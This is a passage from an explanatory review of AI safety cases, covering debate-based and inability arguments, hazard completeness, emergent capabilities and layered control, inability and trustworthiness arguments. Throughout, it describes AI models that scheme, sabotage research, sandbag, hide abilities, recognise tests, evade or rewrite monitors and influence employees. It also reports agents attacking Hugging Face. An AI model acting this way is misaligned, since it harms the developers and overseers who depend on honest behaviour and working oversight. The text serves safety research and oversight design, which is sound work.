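| List of risk models | Governments may keep some attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Choice of proxy tasks | Evaluators may choose tasks that the AI does badly | Have outsiders check the choice |
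| Efforts to bring out ability | Attackers may have better techniques or training data | Set cautious thresholds |
| Absence of sandbagging | A sudden jump in ability could let a model resist the extra training | Track how ability grows across related models |

These responses are brief, and Goemans and colleagues leave full answers to whoever writes a real case. Under Assurance 2.0, the unresolved defeaters would leave the top claim unsupported.

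Most of the uncertainty is in the branch on novel attacks, where the argument is no longer about inability. The developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the AI offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template connects this claim directly to evidence, with no argument between them. The gap matters because the missing argument would have to show that the developer can do all three before severe harm occurs, which the first defeater in the table contradicts.

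The template also measures danger by whether AI raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. An AI that let a novice launch thousands of simple attacks might therefore pass, and Goemans and colleagues say that later versions should cover the number of attacks as well as their sophistication. They also judged that the frontier models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but that judgement applies only to those models. Any inability case no longer holds once a model gains the ability in question. Buhl and colleagues also expected this, and warned that the alternatives to inability arguments did not yet have well-established methods.

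### Starting from a method

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) start from a training method and ask what it could assure, rather than starting from an objective and looking for tests that could support it, as in the cyber template. In debate, two AIs argue over an answer, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards them accordingly. The hope is that people can judge a debate about a question too hard for them to answer directly.

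The sketch is about an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument has four key claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate.
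2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that every error is deliberately harmful and chosen to work together with the others. If the AI took 10,000 actions with ε at 0.1%, for example, about ten could be wrong, and the company would have to show that ten such actions could not do severe harm from inside the data centre.

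The first claim has the largest gap. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. They leave some evidence boxes in their diagram blank and say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch. The sketch's main contribution is a list of research problems, each tied to the claim that a solution would support.

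The finished diagram still runs downward from an objective, but the choice of setting shows that the work began with debate. Debate can at best limit the number of errors, so the sketch needs a setting where a few errors do little damage. It also needs questions that people can judge without much bias, so it leaves out questions about values. An author who starts from a method can fit the claim to what the method can support, so a reviewer should check that the company will really use the AI in that way. M's engineers want the AI on their live servers, where a single bad change might matter. An author who starts from the objective is more likely to write down a claim that no existing method can support, as happened with novel attacks.

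### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where GSN originated. They want safety cases for frontier AI, but argue that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI behave as its developers intend, have adopted the name without much of the practice. The researchers justified safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques. This is a fair warning, though Buhl and colleagues had also given reasons that do not depend on how safety cases have performed in other industries, such as that writing an argument down exposes its gaps.

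Their main complaint is that the argument begins too late. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the case. For AI, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. Yet Clymer and colleagues focus on whether to deploy a finished system.

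Alignment researchers had already partly answered this criticism. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues advised developers to sketch the argument while designing a system, use the sketch to choose safeguards and decide which gaps to work on, and update the case after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief. The criticism applies more to the worked examples than to the general guidance, since Goemans and colleagues mention earlier decisions only in passing in their example.

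A related complaint is that developers treat a failure to find faults as if it were safe design. This describes inability cases well. If the team for M relied only on the 200 failed sabotage attempts, it would not have explained why M should be safe. Goemans and colleagues say in their defence that a full case covering a frontier model's whole life does not seem feasible with existing research, but that making today's implicit arguments explicit is still an improvement.

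Alignment researchers would probably add that nobody knows which training decisions make a model safe. M's developers have to test how removing certain documents from the training data changes M's behaviour, because they cannot calculate the effect in the way an engine maker can calculate how a stronger blade will behave when a bird hits it. Without those tests, a record of careful decisions would be weak evidence. The complaint also fits the debate sketch poorly, because that argument depends mainly on how the developer trains the AI.

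Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis thin. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and engineers identify hazards before they argue about controlling them. One hazard in AI is goal misspecification, which means training a model towards something other than what the developer wanted. They ask whether, if a safety case covers only catastrophes, this counts as a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. Clymer and colleagues had said that they were restricting the term "safety case" for their own purposes and that others could apply it to harms such as bias. That explains the narrow scope, but it does not help a developer find the small faults that could lead to a catastrophe. The cyber template has the same weakness because it names two standard methods of hazard analysis that a developer could use but applies neither.

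Feakins and colleagues also disagree with a 2025 paper by Hilton and others at the AI Security Institute, which they read as implying that evidence about a company's culture and training matters only for less capable systems. They argue that the more capable and less transparent a system is, the more important it is that the people running it work safely. This seems right for M, because its safety case depends on reviewers who keep checking its code after months without trouble.

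Their answer to extreme risk is less convincing. They observe that if using an AI carried any chance of human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They propose the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

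### Cases for the whole system

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN safety case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events come under this goal: the AI having capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different aims. For each event, the argument covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

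For weapons, their reasoning starts with the training data. Developers cannot remove every dangerous fact from it, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users. Unlike a list of test scores, this reasoning shows a reviewer why each safeguard is there.

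The structure is still a decomposition, and Kelly's six steps would produce a very similar one. It covers only two of many possible hazards, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not establish its top goal. Much of the evidence also comes from the research they criticise, and the sources they list for it include the debate sketch, which reports no results of its own.

Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, had published a broader framework, the BIG argument, with other safety engineers in 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy, an integrated case combines social and technical arguments, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as putting more effort into greater risks. The framework covers both narrow AI and general-purpose models. It too works downward, but from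 the whole system in its setting to the AI inside it. A case for M would therefore cover the engineers, reviewers and servers before M's test scores.

### Building cases from reusable parts

In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Ottawa and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposed a standard set of parts for AI safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They agree with the alignment researchers that older methods need changing. They write that developers discover a model's capabilities after training and often have no agreed correct answers to test it against. A supplier may also update a model without asking the company that built a product on it.

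Their parts fall into three groups:

- **Claims** can be assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based.
- **Arguments** can be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative.
- **Evidence** can be empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based or from use in the field.

Templates show how to arrange the parts, and four longer patterns deal with recurring problems, such as what to do when a model changes after approval. Another pattern is for systems with no agreed correct answers, where the author argues that the AI adds no risk beyond that of whatever people already use. M's team might argue, for example, that dangerous flaws are no more common in M's code than in the engineers' own. The argument would be only as good as the comparison, and Lee and colleagues note that many of the existing systems used as baselines were never formally certified.

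The categories overlap by design, so one claim can belong to several. This makes them useful for describing cases and for noticing, for example, that all the evidence is of one kind. They constrain the reasoning less than the five blocks of Assurance 2.0, which require a side-claim strong enough to make each step valid. The proposal partly answers the York criticism about timing, because authors begin the case at design time with the results of a risk assessment and add test results later.

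Lee and colleagues tried their approach on an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders, the bids companies submit for public contracts. Most of the earlier sketches lacked a real application like this. But evaluating tenders is a narrow task that people already do, so the AI's work can be compared with theirs. It is a much easier subject than M, and success there would not show that the same parts could support a claim about catastrophic harm.

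### The dispute over risk cases

Clymer and colleagues also proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, so that evaluators could weigh both sides, as in a trial. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds, and regulators would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case. Their reason came from Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that evaluators may not notice.

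Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Clymer and colleagues gave the idea little space. The objection matters in practice because the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by a large group of experts, cited the recommendation.

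Clymer and colleagues would probably reply that their proposal is different, and they would be right. Haddon-Cave proposed turning safety cases themselves into "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues want a second document, written by people whose job is to argue the other side, which is much closer to what Bloomfield and Rushby call a counter-case. The ministry's decision about risk cases is weak evidence about the value of a second document, especially as Feakins and colleagues do not give the ministry's reasons. The original inventor's intentions do not settle the matter either.

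The stronger part of the objection is that the proposal is underdeveloped. Clymer and colleagues point to the public advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, but they do not test whether evaluators make better decisions about AI after reading a risk case. They also do not say how much access the critics would have. An outside team would need access to M, its monitor and the company's code to argue seriously that M could cause severe harm, and the company would have to give all of this to people it expects to argue against it.

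## Whether a decomposition can be complete when AI capabilities are emergent

An outside team with full access to M could still raise only the dangers its members thought of, and the company's own team has the same limit. This limit matters most for the side-claim that a decomposition leaves nothing out. For M's top claim, that side-claim is "M can cause severe harm only through sabotage, help with attacks or leaked secrets." If there is a fourth way, the top claim can be false even when all three subclaims are true. Emergent capabilities, which appear in larger models without any sign of them in smaller ones, make any such list harder to trust.

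### Lists closed by logic and lists closed by search

Some lists are complete by definition. Any harm either involves human malice or does not, so an argument that covers both cases covers every harm. But a list of the ways M could sabotage code is complete only if the people who wrote it searched well enough.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a trial safety case that uses both kinds of list. It concerns RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance by cause:

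- harm that involves human malice: 1 in 20,000
- harm from scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that RobotCorp does not share: 1 in 40,000
- harm from mistakes: 1 in 40,000

These figures add up to 1 in 10,000, but the sum is valid only if every harm falls under exactly one heading. Barrett and colleagues assign a harm with several causes to its main cause. They list as a defeater that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases, such as a dishonest employee working with a scheming agent.

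Below this level, the scheming branch has to cover every way the agent could do harm through product code or by acting on RobotCorp's own systems. These ways can't be derived from a definition, so the case depends on searching for them.

M's team could try to close its own list by adding a branch for everything else:

severe harm = harm by a listed route, or harm by any other route

This division leaves nothing out. But to show that M will do no harm by any other route, the team has to show that it has missed no dangerous route, which is what it could not show in the first place. The cyber inability template has a branch of this kind for novel attacks. In their 2025 study of that template, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. By the same calculation, if M's team were only 80% confident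 in its catch-all branch, it could be at most 80% confident in the whole argument, however good its evidence on sabotage.

A catch-all branch is still worth writing because it shows what kind of evidence is missing. Testing a listed route again doesn't support this branch, but cutting M off from the internet does, because it blocks every attack that needs a connection, including attacks nobody has imagined.

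### Four ways for something to be missing

A list may omit a whole kind of harm. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three categories: misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model's aims differ from its developer's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the framework leaves out two categories DeepMind has named elsewhere, mistakes and the structural risks of many AI systems acting together. M's three subclaims similarly cover sabotage but not an honest error in code that ends up running on thousands of servers.

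A safety case can list every harm and still miss a route to one of them. RobotCorp's case already listed dangerous product code as a harm, and the company planned to catch it with several automated tools that had different blind spots. Barrett and colleagues then noticed that the agent might help to write those tools. If it did, the tools could share blind spots, and together they might catch no more than one would alone. Barrett and colleagues therefore did not count any tool that the agent had worked on. One could similarly object to DeepMind's premise that an AI needs stealth to cause severe harm, by arguing that there is a route that doesn't require stealth.

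Capabilities or agents that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A safety case that considers one copy of M at a time would have no branch for an attack by many copies.

Bloomfield and colleagues use a system with two subsystems, A and B, to show why interactions need their own claims. Either subsystem is enough to keep the system safe, but an argument for its safety needs three subclaims: the system is safe when only A works, when only B works, and when both work. The third is needed because A and B might interfere with each other. The number of such claims grows quickly with the number of capabilities. If M has ten relevant capabilities, there are 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Nobody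 could test all of these, so the team must either give a reason why most combinations cannot matter or accept the doubt.

Finally, M may gain a capability within the validity window, the period or range of conditions for which its developer claims the case holds. This can happen without retraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.

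Further training can have abrupt effects too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and others continued training one of Meta's Llama 2 models on Basque text. One version also received some English. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version trained only on Basque never made such a jump. Yet the two versions were equally good at predicting Basque text, so a developer who tracked only that usual measure of progress would have seen no difference between them.

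### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If capabilities grew smoothly, M's developers could measure the trend and estimate when M or its successor would become dangerous. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether capabilities grow this way. That year, Jason Wei and others listed 137 abilities on which models perform almost at random until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and others replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

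A long cyberattack shows how scoring can produce a jump. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step attack in a cyber range, a practice network for attacks. Suppose, for simplicity, that the steps are independent and a model has the same chance of success at each one.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

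On a graph of completed attacks, modest progress at each step would look like an ability appearing from almost nothing. Schaeffer's advice, in effect, is to measure success at each step.

That is good advice for getting a warning, but a safety case also has to address harm, which often depends on the whole attack succeeding. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues describe a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. Schaeffer's preferred scoring method counts this as a single wrong token, though the answer is off by 7,000. Similarly, a sabotage attempt that is one character away from working may or may not be close to success.

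Some jumps in capability also remain when the scoring changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes to add numbers longer than any in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore find either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

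Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the right format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, which remained visible when Zhao and colleagues measured a continuous error score instead of counting correct answers. Above 20% all of the versions performed at about the level of guessing or better.

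These models are far smaller than M, and nobody has trained 80 copies of a frontier model to check whether the pattern holds at that scale. If it does, tests of M would be a poor guide to a successor trained the same way, since the two might fall into different groups.

Another reason for caution is that a small change in M's training data could give its next version knowledge that M lacks. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which models learned from web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, learning began abruptly, and this also showed up on a continuous measure.

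The best recent evidence for gradual change comes from Sun and Wang, who analysed two public collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Their sample is much wider than Zhao's, but their curves combine models from many developers. Jumps at different model sizes could average out into a smooth trend, so both results can be right.

The dispute affects safety cases most directly through forecasting, which has a mixed record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyses existing data on predicting task performance from how well smaller models predict text. A straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that well-chosen scoring reduces such irregularities but does not eliminate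 them. It also cites evidence that text prediction tracks capability across model sizes and designs as long as the training data stay the same, though developers rarely keep the data the same for long. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to replace fixed formulas with forecasts based on richer information, but still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

More specific forecasts can do better. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The predictions were based on when a simpler component that induction depends on formed. The rank correlation between this signal and the onset of induction was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of training. Howe limits the claim to small models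 and to named capabilities with a known precursor.

That limit matters more for completeness than the debate over whether capabilities appear in jumps. A team can't plot a curve for an ability it never thought to measure, so even smooth growth would not help it find unlisted harms, unlisted routes or most interactions. Better forecasts would help with capabilities that M's team has already named but M does not yet have. Once M exists, the team can also test for those capabilities directly, though it must still get M to perform at its best.

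### How inability claims expire

An inability claim is about a particular model, used in a particular way, at a particular time. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive tasks, all of which humans can solve, show how quickly a general statement about AI can go out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The conditions were comparable because the September run used a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the tasks.

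The March result remains true of the March model, but a company that had written "frontier models cannot do tasks of this kind" into a six-month safety case would have been wrong before the six months were over. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but RobotCorp's claim could become false in the same way because it covers updates to the agent as well as the version the team tested.

The same model can also do more with different software. On the day of the 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it at any moment. M's team would have to say which of two such results its inability claim is based on, and whether an employee could turn the weaker system into the stronger one.

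Evidence about cyberattacks needs dates as well. The UK AI Security Institute reported results from its 32-step cyber range in April 2026 and again in May, so a team that relied on the April results would have had new ones to consider within weeks. Teams should also record how many steps a model completed, because "did not finish the attack" describes both a model that failed at the start and one that stopped just before the end.

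When new tests contradict an inability claim, the team should find out whether M has changed. If M gained the ability through an update, the claim was true until then. If better prompting brings out an ability that M always had, the claim was false from the beginning, and the company has to review everything M did while the company relied on it.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. M's company could apply this capture-recapture method to hazards by asking two teams to make separate lists of them.

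Suppose team A finds 20 hazards and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists.

1. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards.
2. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, or half of them.
3. If team B finds half of all hazards, its 15 must be half of the total.
4. The estimated total is therefore 30, which leaves 5 that neither team has found.

As a formula, the estimate is

total ≈ (A's hazards × B's hazards) ÷ hazards in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

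The calculation assumes that a hazard on A's list is no more likely than any other to be on B's. Teams that have read the same research will usually break this assumption, because both will tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. The more alike the teams are, the more their lists overlap and the lower the estimate of missed hazards. Suppose there are really 50 hazards. If the teams searched independently, we would expect their lists to have 20 × 15 ÷ 50 = 6 in common. If shared knowledge raises the overlap to 10, the formula gives a total of 30, and the teams believe they have missed 5 hazards when they have missed 25.

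The estimate can also be too high, for example if the company told one team to look at cyberattacks and the other at biology, so that their lists hardly overlapped. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. In Greenwell and colleagues' study of an air traffic safety case, two readers found 15 and 18 fallacies, with 4 in common, or 29 in all. The formula gives an estimate of about 68 fallacies. It would have been 54 if the readers had 5 in common, and 90 if they had 3.

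For M, the estimate is most useful as a warning, because a low overlap shows that the search is unfinished. A high overlap is only weak evidence that the search is complete, unless the teams had different training and sources. The method also counts all hazards equally, though one of the missing five could be worse than the other 29 put together. Finally, it assumes that the set of hazards is fixed. If M improves between the two searches, team B may find hazards that did not exist when team A looked.

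### How the methods cope with each gap

The order in which authors build a safety case affects which omissions they are likely to notice, but they still need to claim that the decomposition is complete, whatever the order.

| Gap | From a claim down | From doubts | From evidence up | Several legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted harm | Depends on the hazard list | Leaves a general doubt open | May turn up in records of use | Little help if all legs use one list |
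| Unlisted route | Better if the split is over outcomes | Prompted by questioning each test | Visible only if someone has taken the route | Helps if one leg ignores routes |
| Interaction | Easily lost between branches | Found by comparing branches | May show in tests of the whole system | One interaction may defeat several legs |
| Capability gained later | Excluded by a narrow scope | A doubt can say what would reopen it | Old results lose value | Containment may outlast inability |

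Splitting the top claim into smaller ones gives each claim a place, which helps a reviewer who asks what happens to harms that fit nowhere. If M's team divides sabotage by method, the argument doesn't cover new methods. Dividing it by what M could change, such as source code, servers or access rights, works better because a new way of changing the source code still falls under an existing branch. The company can also list its own systems more confidently than the methods M might think of. The argument is still weakest on interactions between the parts, because each part goes to a different branch and often to a different engineer.

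Eliminative argumentation needs a complete list too. In Bloomfield and colleagues' system with A and B, the negative argument has the form

A alone fails ∨ B alone fails ∨ A and B fail together ⊃ the system is unsafe

Here "fails" means that the system is not safe in that situation, and ∨ means "or". Any one failure is enough to make the system unsafe, but refuting all three doesn't show that it is safe unless it could be unsafe in no other way. The author must therefore strengthen "if" to "if and only if", which is the completeness claim again. Searching for doubts still helps, because an engineer who has to write "Unless …" under the claim that the monitor catches sabotage may think of M rewriting the monitor.

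Months of records from M's use might reveal a kind of damage that nobody had thought to list, and a team working upward from those records would have to find a claim for it. But the records of a company that is still deciding whether M is safe should not contain the most serious harms. An author who starts from evidence therefore learns most about frequent, minor failures and has to guess which of them could become serious.

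Extra legs of a safety case help when one of them does not depend on knowing how harm would come about. RobotCorp's case has a leg based on physical limits that restrain the robot whatever code it runs. Those limits work equally well against scheming, mistakes and causes that nobody listed. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop another leg, the agent's inability to scheme, from any future version. M's company has no robot to restrain, but it could limit how fast any change reaches its servers and keep the means to reverse it.

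A gain in capability can weaken several legs of the safety argument at once. If M became much better at writing code, it might also become able to hide flaws from reviewers, recognise tests and evade the monitor. Legs that looked separate would turn out to depend on the same assumption about M's skill.

### Whether the remedies work

Because it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a widely released system, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications. Limits on access and use reduce the number of scenarios a case must cover to be complete. If M cannot reach the company's live servers, the team no longer needs to foresee every harmful thing M could do there. Of the remedies, limiting access and use does the most to address harms and routes to harm that nobody has listed.

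Limits need to be enforced, however. RobotCorp's case excludes the agent from the safety case and the review process, but Barrett and colleagues record as a defeater that this exclusion is only a policy so far, and people might break it without anyone noticing. Limits also don't block whatever passes through permitted channels. When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on human insiders, they found that it omitted the possibility of the agent influencing employees. An engineer who trusts M can take an action that M isn't permitted to take. Each limit also makes M less useful, so the company will be under pressure to relax it.

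Safety margins allow for growth in capabilities. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of better prompting and software, and for extra training that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original training. How well a margin works depends on what it measures. On the 32-step attack in the earlier example, a model that improves from 90% to 95% at each step goes from a 3% chance of completing the attack to 19%. That improvement would exceed a margin of ten percentage points on completed attacks but use only half of a ten-point margin on single steps. Lourie and colleagues' results suggest that developers often cannot rely on the past trend to decide how wide the margin should be. A margin also does nothing for a capability that is not on the list, because there is no measurement to base it on.

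Expiry conditions determine when people must stop relying on a case. The simplest is a fixed date, and Buhl and colleagues give the example of a case valid for two years. Two years looks too long for an inability claim, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Observable events make better triggers. RobotCorp's top claim applies to a stated model version, set of permissions and scaffold. If any of these changes, the agent must be tested again, and until it passes, it may propose code but not merge it into the product.

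This rule covers updates well. But it would not apply if an employee discovered that M can do far more when told to work differently, since the model, permissions and scaffold would be unchanged. For example, the jump in models' ability to add large numbers came from a change in prompting. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding triggers for outside discoveries, such as a new jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. M's company would need somebody to look for these discoveries and decide which ones count.

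Monitoring may detect what the triggers miss. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to track indicators of whether each claim still holds. If one claim is that reviewers catch 95% of hidden flaws, the company can keep planting harmless flaws and measuring how many the reviewers catch. To detect unlisted routes, the monitor has to look for unexpected changes instead of known methods. Alarms that combine the activity of many copies of M could reveal an interaction that tests of one copy would miss.

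An alarm can reopen a safety case, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Barrett and colleagues therefore check the agent's code before it enters the product. If they confirm scheming later, they suspend the agent and withdraw everything it has written since the last verified version. This does not remove code from robots already sold, so the company would also have to audit those robots and perhaps recall them. Whatever gets past the earlier checks, the audit and the robot's physical limits remains in the case as a residual risk.

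## 2024 to 2026: combining several safety arguments for one AI system

RobotCorp's code checks and physical limits protect people better together than alone only if no single problem defeats both. AI safety researchers have proposed combining broader arguments in the same way. The team for M could argue that M cannot sabotage the company (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would not try (trustworthiness). If any one of these arguments is sound, M will not cause severe harm by sabotage, so each can serve as a separate leg for that claim.

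The arguments are not interchangeable for every claim. A trustworthy AI system can still make honest mistakes, and one that cannot sabotage its own company may still be able to help an employee attack another. The team has to check that each argument covers the whole claim, because any part that one argument misses is supported only by the others.

Inside a leg, the parts usually depend on each other. For the control leg to hold, the monitoring program has to raise an alarm, a person has to recognise the danger, and staff have to shut M down in time. If any one of these steps fails, the leg fails, so the doubts about each step add up. A second monitor that could stop M by itself would be a real alternative to these three steps. A company that counts the three steps and the second monitor as four "layers" of safety may believe it has four chances to stop M when it has two.

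### Risk as a product of three probabilities

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) shows how the arguments fit together. The risk from scheming is

P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

An argument that the AI is unable to scheme lowers the first factor, and an argument that it is trustworthy lowers the second. The third is low if the AI couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, or if safeguards would stop it from doing so. If the team could show that each factor is 0.1, the risk would be their product, 0.001.

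This multiplication is valid even if the factors are related, because each probability is conditional on the one before. But the evidence for each factor must match its condition. The third factor is about an M that is scheming, so tests in which M cooperates with the testers provide little evidence about it. One mistaken assumption can also make all three estimates too low. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning, and expect any numbers that current methods produce to be poorly calibrated.

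An imaginary company whose AI agent prepares training data for other models serves as the example for these arguments. The danger is that the agent corrupts the data on purpose. All the results are invented, but the order in which the arguments fail is instructive.

1. **Inability to scheme.** The agent does well on tests of the reasoning that scheming requires, and people will not always see its reasoning in use. The company drops this argument.
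2. **Inability to do harm.** Testers tell the agent to corrupt the data in a simulation, and it succeeds about half the time. The company drops this one too.
3. **Control.** A team of experts plays the part of a scheming agent, and the company improves its safeguards until few attacks succeed. Automated monitoring now misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, so 1.495% go undetected. Half of these fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75%.
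4. **Trustworthiness.** The company puts the agent in 1,000 realistic situations that would tempt a scheming AI to misbehave. It acts safely in 99.9% of them.

The final case rests on control, with trustworthiness as a separate supporting argument. Balesni and colleagues don't think a safety case can rest mainly on trustworthiness yet, because researchers don't agree on how to argue that a system is trustworthy.

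The third argument still relies partly on the second. The agent's mistakes halve the risk, so if the next version made none, the risk would double to about 1.5% with the same safeguards. Balesni and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the fourth argument. A scheming AI might act on only one good opportunity in 10,000, in which case 1,000 tests would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching it even once.

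### What could defeat several legs at once

In this example, the control and trustworthiness arguments both rely on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the control argument, probes help to detect harmful actions, and in the trustworthiness argument they check that the agent isn't pretending to behave well. Researchers would have to develop these probes on artificial examples of scheming. If the probes missed real scheming, both arguments would weaken. Balesni and colleagues say that nobody had yet validated probes in the way their example requires.

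Other causes threaten M's legs to different degrees:

| Cause | Inability | Control | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| M recognises tests | M may hide what it can do | Less serious if testers direct the attacks themselves | M may behave well only in tests |
| Evaluators overlook a route to harm | Nobody tests the ability it needs | Nobody tries that attack | Nobody offers M that temptation |
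| M becomes more capable | The claim may become false | M may outdo the experts who tested the safeguards | M may pretend more convincingly |

Control tests are less exposed to the first cause because the testers make M attack rather than waiting to see whether it misbehaves. But the testers still have to get M's best effort, and all three main arguments that Balesni and colleagues propose (the two kinds of inability, and control) assume that they do.

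Shared training data can also make safeguards fail together. If M's company built the monitor from M, the monitor would probably miss the same flaws that M does. In Balesni and colleagues' example, the company trains its probes and its monitor on different data to make this less likely.

### Dung and Mai's analysis of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far techniques for making AI safe share weaknesses. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1.

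They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** AIs argue against each other in front of a judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
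- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail and judged, by argument, which conditions threaten which techniques.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
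|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
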